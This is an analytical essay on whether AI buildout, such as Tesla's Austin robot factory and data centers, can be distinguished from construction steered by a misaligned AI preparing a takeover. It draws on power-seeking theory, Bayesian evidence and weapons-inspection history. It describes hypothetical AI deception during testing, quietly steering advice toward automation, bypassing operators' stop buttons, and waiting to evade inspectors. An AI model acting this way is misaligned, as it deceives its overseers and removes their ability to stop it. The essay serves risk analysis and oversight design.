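# Can commercial AI construction be told apart from preparation for an AI takeover?

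## What is being told apart, and why it matters

The AI buildout is the construction of data centers, chip plants, power supply and automated factories for artificial intelligence. Companies do most of the building, for profit, and states back it to gain an advantage over other states. People who study the risks of advanced AI worry that an AI system with goals its makers never intended might also want these things built, since with enough machines and electricity it could keep running without human help. It is hard to tell from outside which motive is behind the construction, because both call for much the same buildings.

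Tesla's site in Austin, Texas, is a good example. Tesla is building a factory there for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Drone footage shows the steel frame nearly complete, and chief executive Elon Musk's long-term target is ten million robots a year, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla already runs two data centers at the plant, Cortex 1 and Cortex 2, with a combined capacity of more than 205 megawatts, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Cortex 2 alone has the computing power of more than 130,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to company figures in Converge Digest's *Tesla activates Cortex 2 data center at GigaTexas*. Tesla also makes battery cells in Texas and is building a chip plant in Austin, where it plans to commission equipment in 2027, as ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*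 (2026) reports. *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant* (Stimson, 2026) describes a much larger chip plant near Houston that would supply the robots, Tesla's driverless cars and data centers in space.

One company, Tesla, is assembling robots, the computers that train them, the batteries that power them and, before long, the chips inside them. Tesla gives an ordinary business reason for each, and nothing in these accounts suggests another. Cortex 2 trains driving software as well as robots, and the Austin chip plant should protect Tesla from shortages of logic and memory chips. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that robot production has begun at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, and that the first units go to an internal training program before they work in Tesla's own factories. It adds that Tesla has confirmed no date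 for outside sales. Musk expects to begin deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. For now, Tesla is the only customer for its robots, as it would be at the start of either a cautious commercial rollout or a self-expanding machine economy.

Musk has even advertised the resemblance. In a post on 3 February 2026, which Finviz (2026) reproduces, he called Optimus the first "Von Neumann machine", meaning a machine that can copy itself from raw materials, and said it would be "capable of building civilization by itself on any viable planet."

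Suppose an AI system helped plan a site like this one, and favored robots and on-site computing because it hoped to use them later against its owners' wishes. The building permits and the placement of the cranes would be the same, and shareholders might do equally well. Any difference would be in how the plan was made or in what the control software allowed once the plant was running, and drone footage would not show either.

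### Misaligned AI and takeover preparation

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment more broadly, as any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Its example is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, and it leaves open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. The narrower definition is more useful here because the broader one includes chatbots that behave offensively but have no plans to build anything. The narrower definition is close to the "takeover avoidance" sense in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), which counts a system as misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real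 world.

On that view, a misaligned system has a reason to hide its real objective until people can no longer interfere. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI takeover as AI systems disempowering the humans who try to control them. It applies the same reasoning to training, where a capable enough system could fake good behavior while its developers test it and seek power afterwards. If this reasoning is right, nobody can settle the purpose of a factory by asking the AI that recommended it, and evidence has to come from elsewhere.

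Takeover preparation is construction that a misaligned AI steers so that people cannot stop it when it later acts against their wishes. A robot factory that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands does not qualify unless such an AI influenced its construction for that purpose. The usual explanation for why an AI with an unrelated goal would want factories is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals call for the same means, such as resources, computing power and survival.

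### Four cases that look alike

Arguments about the buildout often run four situations together.

In the first case, plain commerce, humans build for profit and no AI steers. Commerce alone could take the world a long way toward fully automated industry. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, predicts in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, AI companies, chip plants and the firms that equip them will race to automate because it is faster and cheaper. If she is right, greed and competition would produce a heavily automated supply chain anyway, so finding one would be weak evidence of motive.

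In later capture, humans also build for profit, and no AI has designs on the result during construction. A misaligned AI appears afterwards, perhaps years later, and uses what they built. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation, based on what would happen to a sector's output if the people left. Farming today would stop, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone could produce something, however little. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the humans, and supremacy when output would rise if the humans left, as it would for a team trying to win as many chess games as possible per dollar. Once machines reach supremacy in AI production, which covers chips, power plants and everything else AI systems run on, Cotra thinks every country would depend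 on a fully automated military and a takeover would be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted one.

A plant built for commercial reasons could be seized later. That is a real danger, but it is different from takeover preparation, and an inspector who examined the building site perfectly would correctly conclude that the project was commercial. It could help to check separately how easily a person or an AI could seize the plant once it runs.

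In steered construction, the case that worries people most, a misaligned AI influences construction through advice or management while the humans still profit. For example, a company might consult an AI system on where to put a plant, how many robots to order and whether to keep a human night shift. Every recommendation might be defensible on cost. The AI need only favor the option that leaves fewer people able to intervene whenever the choice is close. Cotra also allows for cruder methods, in which AI systems manipulate or coerce some humans into providing infrastructure, perhaps in secret. Only steered construction meets the definition of takeover preparation, and the owners may sincerely believe they are running an ordinary business.

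The remaining possibility is a human power grab, in which a group uses AI to prepare its own seizure of power. Making AI systems obedient does not remove this danger and may increase it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned artificial general intelligence would serve human goals, and so would give whoever controls it an unparalleled concentration of power. A hidden reserve of robots or computing time could belong to either a human conspiracy or a misaligned AI. A human conspiracy at least has members who can leak information, quarrel or testify.

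The most important comparison is between plain commerce and steered construction. A plant can begin as plain commerce and become steered construction after its owners hand purchasing or expansion decisions to an AI system, or replace one AI model with another. Checking only the original investment decision would miss this change.

### Self-sufficient AI and the time it leaves

Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI is much of the reason to look at buildings and not only at the AI systems themselves. She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

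To meet this standard, the AIs would have to keep themselves running by repairing and eventually replacing the grid, the chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, they could at first run more copies on the same hardware by writing more efficient code, but those gains would run out. After that they would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power sources. In the longer run they would have to invent substitutes for whatever ran short. Cotra is explicit that capability alone is not enough. An AI that could run a power plant through robots does not count as self-sufficient if the robots are not in place and people still do the work. The milestone therefore depends on what people build and install, which an outsider can partly observe.

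Self-sufficiency matters to the question of takeover because misaligned AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would not survive either. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a later debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee expected it to take much longer. He put the chance within 20 years at under 10 percent, gave 50 years as his median and thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

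Lee's doubts come mostly from watching robots and from the thin profit margins of the businesses that use them. Six years ago he thought sidewalk delivery robots were ready to spread, but they are still not everywhere. He doubts that current robot hands come close to human ones, and he expects that for most jobs a cheap specialized machine plus a human helper will beat a humanoid. Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" are the bigger obstacle, and she expects those to improve quickly.

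Lee and Cotra disagree less about a weaker milestone, an economy in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee accepts that this might be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. They still disagree about how many people it would take. Lee thinks a modern economy has too many scattered jobs, such as attending to a fault at a particular mine in Chile, for a few thousand people to fill. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of humans, and she wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough. Full self-sufficiency is therefore too late a point to start paying attention, and Cotra says that nobody should wait for it before putting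 safeguards in place.

If a misaligned AI needs robots and factories before it can do without people, then people have time to step in. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see the conventional robot infrastructure an AI was building and attack it before it was finished. But seeing it only helps if they recognize what it is for. Anyone with a drone can watch the Austin robot factory go up, and nobody has cause to attack it, because a robot factory is a normal thing for a company to build. The essay makes an exception for a fully robotized world in which every household owns a robot, and ordinary commerce could create that world.

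It is unclear how much time there would be, and claims that it would be plenty or far too little are mostly guesses. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that many routes to takeover run through AI control of new physical infrastructure, and that faster industrial growth would make the danger arrive sooner. It expects growth to come first from AI systems that direct human workers and then from fully autonomous robot factories, which suggests that the early steps would look like better management. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long highly capable AIs would need to carry out physical projects.

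AIs could also shorten or avoid the window. If they inherited the world's existing chips and solar panels, they would not need a working chip plant on the first day, so they might have to build only a modest amount beforehand. Cotra raises a stranger possibility, in which very capable systems direct laboratory work toward tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines and skip the robot factories. She says it is hard to be confident that the probability of this is very low. Watching the buildout would give little warning of it. For the slower route through factories and robots, she thinks it helps to ask how misaligned AIs would become self-sufficient, since any attempt would have to include steps in that direction, and people could watch for them.

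### Four features an outsider could check

Four observable features might help to separate plain commerce from steered construction. Ownership, meaning who holds legal title to a facility and who is entitled to its profits, should show who gains from it and who must answer for it. Operating control of an automated facility is the practical ability to start, stop, redirect and understand it, whoever owns it. This should show whether people could still halt the machines. Dual-use capacity, the ability to serve a hostile purpose as well as a commercial one, should show what a plant could do beyond its stated job. Unexplained demand is spending, inputs or computing use that no known customer, product or plan accounts for, and it should reveal an undeclared purpose.

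## When evidence can reveal a builder's purpose

None of these four features can reveal a builder's purpose unless a misaligned AI would build differently from a company that wants profit. The argument that makes people worry about AI takeover also gives reason to expect little difference in the buildings themselves.

### Why different goals call for the same buildings

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI with a harmless goal could still cause harm. He expected advanced systems to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their designers built them to do. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone counteracts them.

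The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis of instrumental convergence. He starts from the premise that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine might want only to calculate more decimal places of pi. He then argues that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a small goal might not limit how many resources an AI gathered, since an AI that had to make 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had really made 32. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he went further and called existential catastrophe "the default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. Gallow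 quotes and disputes this claim in *Instrumental Convergence?*.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the clearest account of why chips and power plants belong on the list. It measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries the agent can choose among, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. When a new position widens that range in every direction, the agent gets better at bringing about whatever it might want. Tarsney proves that an agent that maximizes its expected utility will then almost certainly choose the new position, whatever its goals are, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. He gives money, energy and computing power as examples of things that can widen the range this way, but admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that a resource helps with every goal.

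A company that wants to sell AI services or robots needs chips, electricity to run them and machines to make things. An AI with some unrelated goal needs electricity and replacement chips to keep running, and machines to change anything outside a computer. Both have to find land, wait for a grid connection and order from the same few suppliers, and both would rather pay less and finish sooner, so they will tend to choose the same site and similar equipment. An AI that works inside the company has another reason to go along with the owners' plans, since the company can keep building only if it makes money.

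The more closely instrumental convergence holds, the less a robot factory reveals about its builder's purpose, because a profit-seeking company and a misaligned AI would be about equally likely to want it. They would differ only over things that are useful to one and not the other, such as people's ability to shut the factory down.

### What the theorems prove and what the critics deny

Several researchers have tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model the world as a finite set of states, each of which earns the agent a reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

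$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R(s)* is the reward for being in state *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. *V\** is the most total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and has power 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

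They then prove that it is usually best to keep options open, where "usually" refers to a count of reward functions. Any reward function can be turned into others by reshuffling its rewards among the states. If one branch of the world contains a copy of everything available in another, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favor the larger branch as favor the smaller one. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run patterns of play within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it best to stay alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

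Applying these results to factories is conjecture. Turner and colleagues guess that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In a small example in their appendix, the best move for two-thirds of reward functions is toward a position with power 2/3 rather than one with power 3/4. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the approach to agents that are far from optimal. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner calls the original focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame".

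Other critics object to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care so little about anything else that it would accept everyone's permanent disempowerment to gain power. The usefulness of power does not establish that an AI would care so little. Thorstad also objects to counting states. If we replace the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either shutdown is then easy to arrange, or counting states is a poor guide to behavior.

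Gallow uses decision theory to reach a milder conclusion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes him as finding that randomly chosen desires produce "only biases, not guarantees" toward particular choices. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

Nearly all of this criticism concerns how likely an AI is to want a takeover. The critics do not deny that electricity and factories would be useful to an AI that wanted one. If they are right, people should start with a lower probability that any given project is takeover preparation, but a robot factory would still be weak evidence either way.

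Tarsney himself raises a reservation that matters more to an inspector, proving that no convergent measure of power can rank every pair of options when the agent's goals are unknown. An easily satisfied agent will mostly want protection against a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to satisfy will want a better chance at a few excellent ones. An inspector therefore cannot predict from theory alone which unusual features a misaligned AI would pay extra for.

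### How much an observation should change a belief

The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how much a feature reveals. It is the feature's probability if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Here the explanations are steered construction and plain commerce. If 60 percent of steered projects had their own power supply and 50 percent of ordinary ones did, the ratio would be 60/50, or 1.2.

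The ratio is applied to the prior, an estimate of how likely steered construction was before anyone looked at the evidence. Nobody has measured how often steered construction happens, so the prior of 1 percent used here is only an illustration. Written as odds, it is 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by a feature's ratio gives new odds, which can be turned back into a probability. A feature with a ratio of 10 makes the odds 10 to 99, or about 9 percent, while a feature with a ratio of 1.2 leaves the probability at about 1.2 percent. The ratios of several features can be multiplied together if the features are independent, meaning that under either explanation one feature does not make another more or less likely.

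| Evidence found | Combined ratio | Probability of steered construction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1% |
| One feature with ratio 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Five independent features, each with ratio 1.2 | 2.49 | 2.5% |
| One feature with ratio 10 | 10 | 9.2% |
| Two independent features, each with ratio 10 | 100 | 50% |

Passing even odds would take 26 independent features, each with a ratio of 1.2. Collecting weak clues is therefore a slow way to learn about a motive, even when the clues are independent, which they rarely are.

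A company that decides to make its own robots will probably also want its own batteries, computers and chips, as Tesla does in Texas. Suppose half of commercial projects and 60 percent of steered projects follow this all-in-one strategy, and that projects that follow it have all five features while the others have none. Each feature alone has a ratio of 1.2, and so do all five together, because they result from a single decision. The probability is still 1.2 percent, and an analyst who multiplied the ratios would wrongly get 2.5 percent. The error hardly matters with ratios this small, but with five features at a ratio of 3, the same mistake turns 3 percent into 71 percent.

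Because features of a project can depend on each other, two that are uninformative separately can also be informative together. A company might pay for a guaranteed grid supply, or for enough generators to run for a year without the grid, but it would seldom pay for both. An AI that feared someone would cut its power might want both. If each feature appeared in half of commercial projects and half of AI-steered ones, neither would be evidence by itself. But if both appeared together in 5 percent of commercial projects and 25 percent of AI-steered ones, finding the pair would multiply the odds that a project was AI-steered by 5.

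Finding nothing in an inspection is usually only weak evidence that a project is commercial. Suppose one in ten steered projects would have a telltale feature, compared with one in a hundred commercial projects. Finding the feature multiplies the odds that a project is steered by 10. Not finding it multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, which lowers a 1 percent estimate only to about 0.9 percent. A clean inspection would be reassuring only if nearly every steered project had the feature.

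This arithmetic assumes that the ratio stays constant, but the ratio will change if a misaligned AI knows what the inspectors are looking for and can avoid it.

### When a deceiver copies the honest builder

Signaling theory is about people who know something about themselves that others cannot see. The economist Michael Spence set it out in 1973 with the example of education. In his model, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. A year of schooling costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the able worker gets the schooling, because it costs 0.75 and raises pay by 1. The less able worker does not, because it would cost 1.5. Schooling then sorts the workers even if it teaches them nothing, which economists call a separating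 equilibrium. If employers ask for only half a year, both kinds of worker find it worthwhile, so employers learn nothing from the certificate and will stop paying extra for it. When both kinds behave alike, economists call it a pooling equilibrium, and the likelihood ratio of the behavior is 1.

A builder's promises can reveal its purpose in the same way. Suppose a government approves a plant only if outsiders control a switch that cuts its power. Approval is worth 10 to both an ordinary company and a misaligned AI advising a company, and the switch would lose the company 2 in efficiency. If the switch would wreck the AI's plans, a loss to it of 50, the AI will steer the company away from the project or fight the condition, so outsiders can learn something from who accepts it. But if the AI expects to get around the switch in a few years, it might expect to lose only 3 and recommend the switch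 as readily as an honest adviser would. Whether the condition separates the two therefore depends on how long people can enforce it.

A signal can't distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones if both lose nothing by sending it. Thorstad asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether, if its only goal were to cure cancer quickly, it would give every living human tumors to speed up research, and it refused. He takes this as a sign that language models understand which means are unacceptable. It may well be one, but a misaligned system that understood the question would also refuse, since it would lose nothing by refusing.

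Steered construction differs from the case of Spence's workers because the company that applies for permission is not the deceiver. Its owners may know nothing of the AI's plans, and would then let inspectors in and pass any test of good faith. A useful signal therefore has to be something that would set back the AI's plans, even if it costs the shareholders little.

Bostrom suggests that an agent that wanted others to trust it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify this. If people could check an AI's goals this way, they would have much less need to infer them from its buildings. They cannot yet do so reliably because even current systems are hard to interpret. Researchers instead run experiments on AI motives, but these experiments have problems too.

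A building feature has a high likelihood ratio for takeover preparation only if it is seldom found in ordinary companies' buildings and usually visible in those of misaligned AIs. Companies will seldom build a feature that earns them nothing. A misaligned AI will want the feature if it helps with a takeover, and outsiders will see it if hiding it or doing without it would greatly hinder the AI. Arms-control scholars look for much the same thing in dual-use plants and call it distinguishability.

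Most possible signs of takeover preparation have a commercial explanation, are easy to hide, or aren't necessary for a takeover. A robot factory would help with a takeover and nobody can hide it, but it earns money. A secret way around the operators' stop button earns nothing and would be very useful to an AI, but it might take only a few lines of software and leave the site looking the same. A warehouse of idle robots that no customer has ordered is stronger evidence, because storing them costs money and takes space. Still, an overconfident company might stockpile robots too, and an AI could do without the warehouse if it expected the company's working fleet to grow large enough. The most telling case would be a company that paid extra, year after year, to run a plant without people when human staff would have been cheaper. Competition lawyers have a related idea, the economic-sense test,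 for judging whether a move would still be profitable if it did not hurt rivals.

### An AI that waits

A capable enough AI might never reveal its purpose. It could recommend only what was also profitable, and wait. Cotra expects competition to automate the AI supply chain in any case, so the robots, chip plants and power stations would be built without the AI pushing for them. Their owners would hand over control one task at a time to save money. The AI would act exactly as an honest adviser would, so every feature would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and more observations would not help tell the two apart.

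Bostrom describes how an AI with an alien goal might cooperate and promote human welfare for as long as that was the best way to pursue its goal. Once it expected to do better by destroying humanity, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". It might not have to wait for full automation. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* suggests that it could have existing robots build better robot factories until it was self-sufficient. If so, the most revealing construction would happen after the takeover had begun, when inspectors could do little about it.

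But waiting is also risky for the AI. Developers replace their models often, and a successor might have different goals. Another AI might take the opportunity first, or people might get better at detecting misalignment. If these risks gave the AI a 20 percent chance each year of losing its opportunity, it would have about a 33 percent chance of still having it after five years. An AI with a 20 percent chance of success today would then gain by waiting five years only if the delay raised its chance of success above 61 percent, assuming it still had the opportunity. That pressure might lead it to push for robots or spare computing capacity before they were profitable.

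The pressure may be weaker than it looks. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an artificial agent might care whether its goals survive but not much about any particular copy. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals could leave the waiting to them. Strong rivals might also deter it from attempting a takeover at all. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence best predicts the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict fairly little in a world of many strong competitors, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. Inspectors in such a world would find less evidence partly because there would be less preparation.

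An AI that tries to recommend only profitable options can still misjudge which ones will be profitable, and it would make thousands of these predictions over a few years. If it quietly favored automation whenever a choice was close, the pattern might show up in the company's records even though no single decision looked odd. For example, if an honest adviser would split close decisions evenly and a steering adviser would pick the option with fewer people 60 percent of the time, each choice for fewer people multiplies the odds of steering by 1.2, and each choice the other way multiplies them by 0.8. If the adviser is steering, it would take about 230 close decisions on average to raise the estimated probability of steering from 1 percent to 50 percent. An AI that picked the option with fewer people only 52 percent of the time could make about 5,700 close decisions before the evidence against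 it was as strong, but it would change a much smaller share of them. It is harder to know which decisions were really close, because the AI may have supplied the cost estimates.

The most important reply is that an AI planning a takeover must eventually put control ahead of profit. If it always did what was profitable for its owners, it would simply be a good adviser. It matters a great deal to an inspector whether the AI makes that choice during construction or only at the very end, and this depends partly on whether Cotra or Lee is right. If Lee is right that a cheap machine plus a human helper will beat a humanoid robot at most jobs, the commercial economy will keep needing people. An AI that wanted to do without them would have to buy robots that lost money, and somebody could notice. If Cotra is right that machines will eventually outperform people throughout AI production, an AI might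 get everything it needed through profitable orders alone.

The waiting argument is therefore a good reason not to clear a project based on its buildings, but a weaker reason to stop looking for evidence, since a hurried or clumsy AI would leave some. Any AIs that inspectors catch are probably not the most capable.

### Acting without certainty

People do not have to be sure of a builder's purpose before they act. Let *p* be the probability that a project is takeover preparation, and suppose that stopping real preparation does 100 units of good and stopping an innocent project does 1 unit of harm. Stopping is then justified when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/101, about 1 percent. If *p* starts at about 1 percent, a feature 10 times as likely in takeover preparation as in an innocent project raises it to about 9 percent. That is far above the threshold, even though the project is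 still about 91 percent likely to be innocent.

The rule is too easy to satisfy. At the prior of 1 percent, before anyone has inspected anything, the expected gain from stopping is 1 and the expected loss is 0.99. Anyone who followed the rule would stop this project and every other project with the same prior without inspecting any of them, so the assumptions deserve a closer look.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the prior. If the prior is 0.1 percent, an inspector needs a feature with a ratio of about 10 to reach the threshold, and if it is 0.01 percent, a ratio of about 100. Nobody knows which prior is closer to the truth, and Thorstad's objections are reasons to pick a low one. The stakes matter just as much, because they set the threshold. Someone who thinks a takeover would be a million times as bad as a wrong stop will get a threshold of one in a million, and it is hard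 to name an AI factory whose probability of being takeover preparation is certainly lower than that.

The figure of 100 also assumes that stopping the plant would prevent the takeover. It might not, because another company might build the same plant or the AI might have other routes. If the chance of success were only one in ten, the expected gain would fall to 10 and the threshold would rise to about 9 percent. The cost of 1 is for a single plant. Stopping the whole buildout would probably cost much more per plant, since other businesses would lose services they had planned around and a state that took fewer precautions might pull ahead.

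Most real choices fall between stopping a project and leaving it alone. An inspection that cost 0.05 and would catch half of all real cases in time would be worthwhile if the probability of takeover preparation were at least 0.1 percent. Against an AI that waited and did only what was profitable, the same inspection might catch one case in a hundred, and the threshold would rise to 5 percent. Precautions that do not depend on detection are less affected by how well an AI hides its purpose. If a power switch that people really controlled cost 0.05 and would defeat half of all takeover attempts, its threshold would stay at 0.1 percent even against a well-hidden purpose, as long as the AI could not get around the switch.

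## How weapons inspectors have judged dual-use plants

Weapons inspectors have often had to work out what a plant was for when its owner had an innocent explanation. In several cases the plant's real purpose later became known, so we can check how well the inspectors judged and which evidence misled them. Political scientists have also compared technologies to find out why rival states manage to limit and inspect some but not others.

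### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so calling a plant dual-use reveals little about how hard it will be to judge. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), instead rate technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely and deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy.

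Physical appearance is one guide to distinguishability. It helps with warships, which have heavy guns and armor that freighters lack, but not with microscopic germs. Vaynman and Volpe also ask whether the military and civilian versions come from the same equipment and methods, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can adapt it to new ones. It is low for nuclear technology, which is expensive and has few uses besides bombs and electricity generation, and high for drones.

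Inspectors who cannot tell the two uses apart from a distance have to look more closely, perhaps from inside the plant. If the technology is also highly integrated, a closer look reveals much that is unrelated to the agreement. An inspector who visited a civilian drone factory to enforce a ban on armed drones would also learn how its commercial power systems worked and how many military drones the country could build in a war. The inspected state may therefore refuse any visit thorough enough to show whether it is complying. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of hard-to-distinguish uses and high integration the "dead zone" for arms control.

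They tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies. Some of these changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites (2 cases): rivals agreed limits with little dispute over civilian look-alikes | Warships, combat aircraft, armored vehicles (16 cases): many limits, checked from a distance or by restricted inspections |
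| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons (6 cases): some limits, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | Drones, cyber weapons, later satellites (5 cases): almost no agreements |

The most persuasive cases are those in which military and civilian technology became easier to tell apart while the same two superpowers were negotiating. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for spaceflight, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

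Space weapons became harder to tell apart from peaceful spacecraft. In the 1960s, American analysts were confident that they could recognize a Soviet bomb in orbit. Within about a decade, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and ordinary businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one.

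The evidence is weaker for the dead zone itself, which has only five cases. One of them produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though it has no working system of verification. Vaynman and Volpe themselves also rated both the technologies and the outcomes. More importantly for the buildout, they left out components such as microprocessors, supporting technologies such as electricity, and the means of production. They expected most of these to be hard to tell apart and highly integrated, and no treaty limits them. But they did not count the absence of treaties as support for their argument, because states had little reason to seek such limits. Applying their findings to chip plants and robot factories is therefore an extrapolation.

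Their idea of distinguishability adapts one from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who asked in 1978 when a state can tell whether a rival is arming for attack or for defense. If offensive and defensive weapons differ, peaceful states can recognize each other. They also get a warning, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first and can seldom do so quickly or in secret. One sign of planned aggression is building more than defense requires. When Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defense, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack, and asked what the additional arms were for. Another sign is building something with no commercial value, such as a transport link that only an army would use.

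Jervis thought such inferences useful but easy to get wrong. States underestimate how threatening they look to others, so a nervous state may build more than its neighbors think it needs. Defensive works can also support an attack. Germany fortified its western border in the 1930s partly to keep France from interfering with its plans in Central Europe. A state correctly judged peaceful may also become aggressive later. Similarly, an AI could decide to use a factory for a takeover even if no AI had such plans while it was being built.

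### Al Hakam

Iraq began building a plant at Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad, in 1988. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of banned weapons. Iraq told UNSCOM's inspectors that the plant made protein for animal feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops, and that everything there had a "strictly peacetime application", as the Middle East Policy Council recounts. At first the inspectors noticed that several biological sites could serve civilian or military purposes but found no conclusive evidence linking them to past weapons work, according to a later United Nations review (2003).

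The buildings did have odd features. GlobalSecurity's *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, which draws on the inspectors' reports, describes fine filters on the air entering and leaving the animal house. Such filters would make sense for experiments with infectious agents, but a feed plant has no use for them. Iraq said they were meant to stop animal diseases from spreading. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building, Iraq said that page had been lost. Iraq had also built what it called one of the world's largest plants of its kind without any public announcement or visits from foreign contractors. It had lied about where an imported fermenter would go.

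Stronger evidence came from bookkeeping. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance, comparing what Iraq had acquired with what it could show it had used or still held. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes the commission's view that this review "reinforced the suspicion" about Al Hakam. The main discrepancy was in growth medium, a nutrient used to grow bacteria. In April, the United Nations (1995) reported that one Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of it in 1988, supposedly for hospital tests. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate they would have used less than 1,000 kilograms before the manufacturer's guarantee expired after four or five years.

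Iraq called the order a one-time mistake, although it bought more medium in 1989 and 1990. Carelessness might explain ordering far too much, but not ordering it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, when hospitals buy packs of a kilogram or less and the medium spoils quickly once opened. The order also left out the kinds that hospitals used most and included kinds suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying small amounts through its own channel, including a few kilograms of two media. The other agency had bought more than two tons of those media only months before. A weapons program would explain all of these details, whereas Iraq's explanation required a separate mistake for almost every one. Inspectors could not account for 17 of the 39 tons. Iraq said that rioters had destroyed them in provincial hospitals, and produced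 distribution documents that it later admitted it had "recreated".

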